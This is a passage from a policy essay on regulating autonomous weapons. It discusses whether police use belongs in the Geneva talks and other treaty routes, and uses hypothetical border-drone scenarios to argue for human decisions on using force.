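Another objection to including policing in the Geneva talks is that police and interior ministries are barely involved in them, and many governments regard policing as a domestic matter. Including it could give reluctant states another reason to block everything. Human Rights Watch seems to accept some of this concern. Its representative, Bonnie Docherty, told the experts in September that the text should refer to human rights law and prohibit systems that target people, but that these changes "can wait for negotiations". Waiting was reasonable when a mandate to negotiate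 seemed possible, but the conference did not grant one, so negotiations on these changes may never begin.

Negotiators would also have to decide which police devices to cover. In November 2022, the Associated Press reported that Israel had installed remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank that could fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets and used AI to track targets. Soldiers still fired them. If software took over the firing, a treaty about "lethal" weapons might not apply, although tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets can blind people and occasionally kill them. A treaty on any autonomous use of force would cover such turrets, but it might also cover an alarm that automatically releases gas in a bank vault. Negotiators could solve this drafting problem with a list of exceptions.

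The 2001 amendment lets new protocols set their own scope, so the Convention does not strictly prevent states from including the police. They would have to agree by consensus, which is unlikely while three military powers oppose binding rules even for war. The General Assembly is more promising because it can deal with human rights law and with force outside armed conflict, as Stop Killer Robots (2024) argued when it supported that year's resolution. States could also copy the Ottawa Convention, whose parties promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", which covers use by police as well as soldiers, in peace and in war.

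### The three people and an automatic gun

In peacetime, border police should not let an armed drone decide alone to use lethal force, and human rights law already gives them almost no room to do so. A Geneva agreement limited to armed conflict would not stop them from buying drones that can fire without human approval. Only national law or a wider treaty could do that.

In the front-line version, suppose the drone flies closer and the operator sees that the smallest of the three is a girl of about six with a radio. She may be guiding the two soldiers to the post. Even if a lawyer told him she was taking part in hostilities, he could refuse to shoot her and warn his own troops to take cover. An automatic gun set to engage everyone on the path would have fired before anyone knew how old she was. The ban the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want would forbid that setting but still allow the post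 to defend itself automatically against incoming drones.

In the ceasefire version, one of the three might be a defector who keeps walking after the broadcast because he fears soldiers on his own side. The operator can wait another minute and try again. An engineer could program the gun to wait too, but someone would still have to decide how to interpret the man's silence after that.
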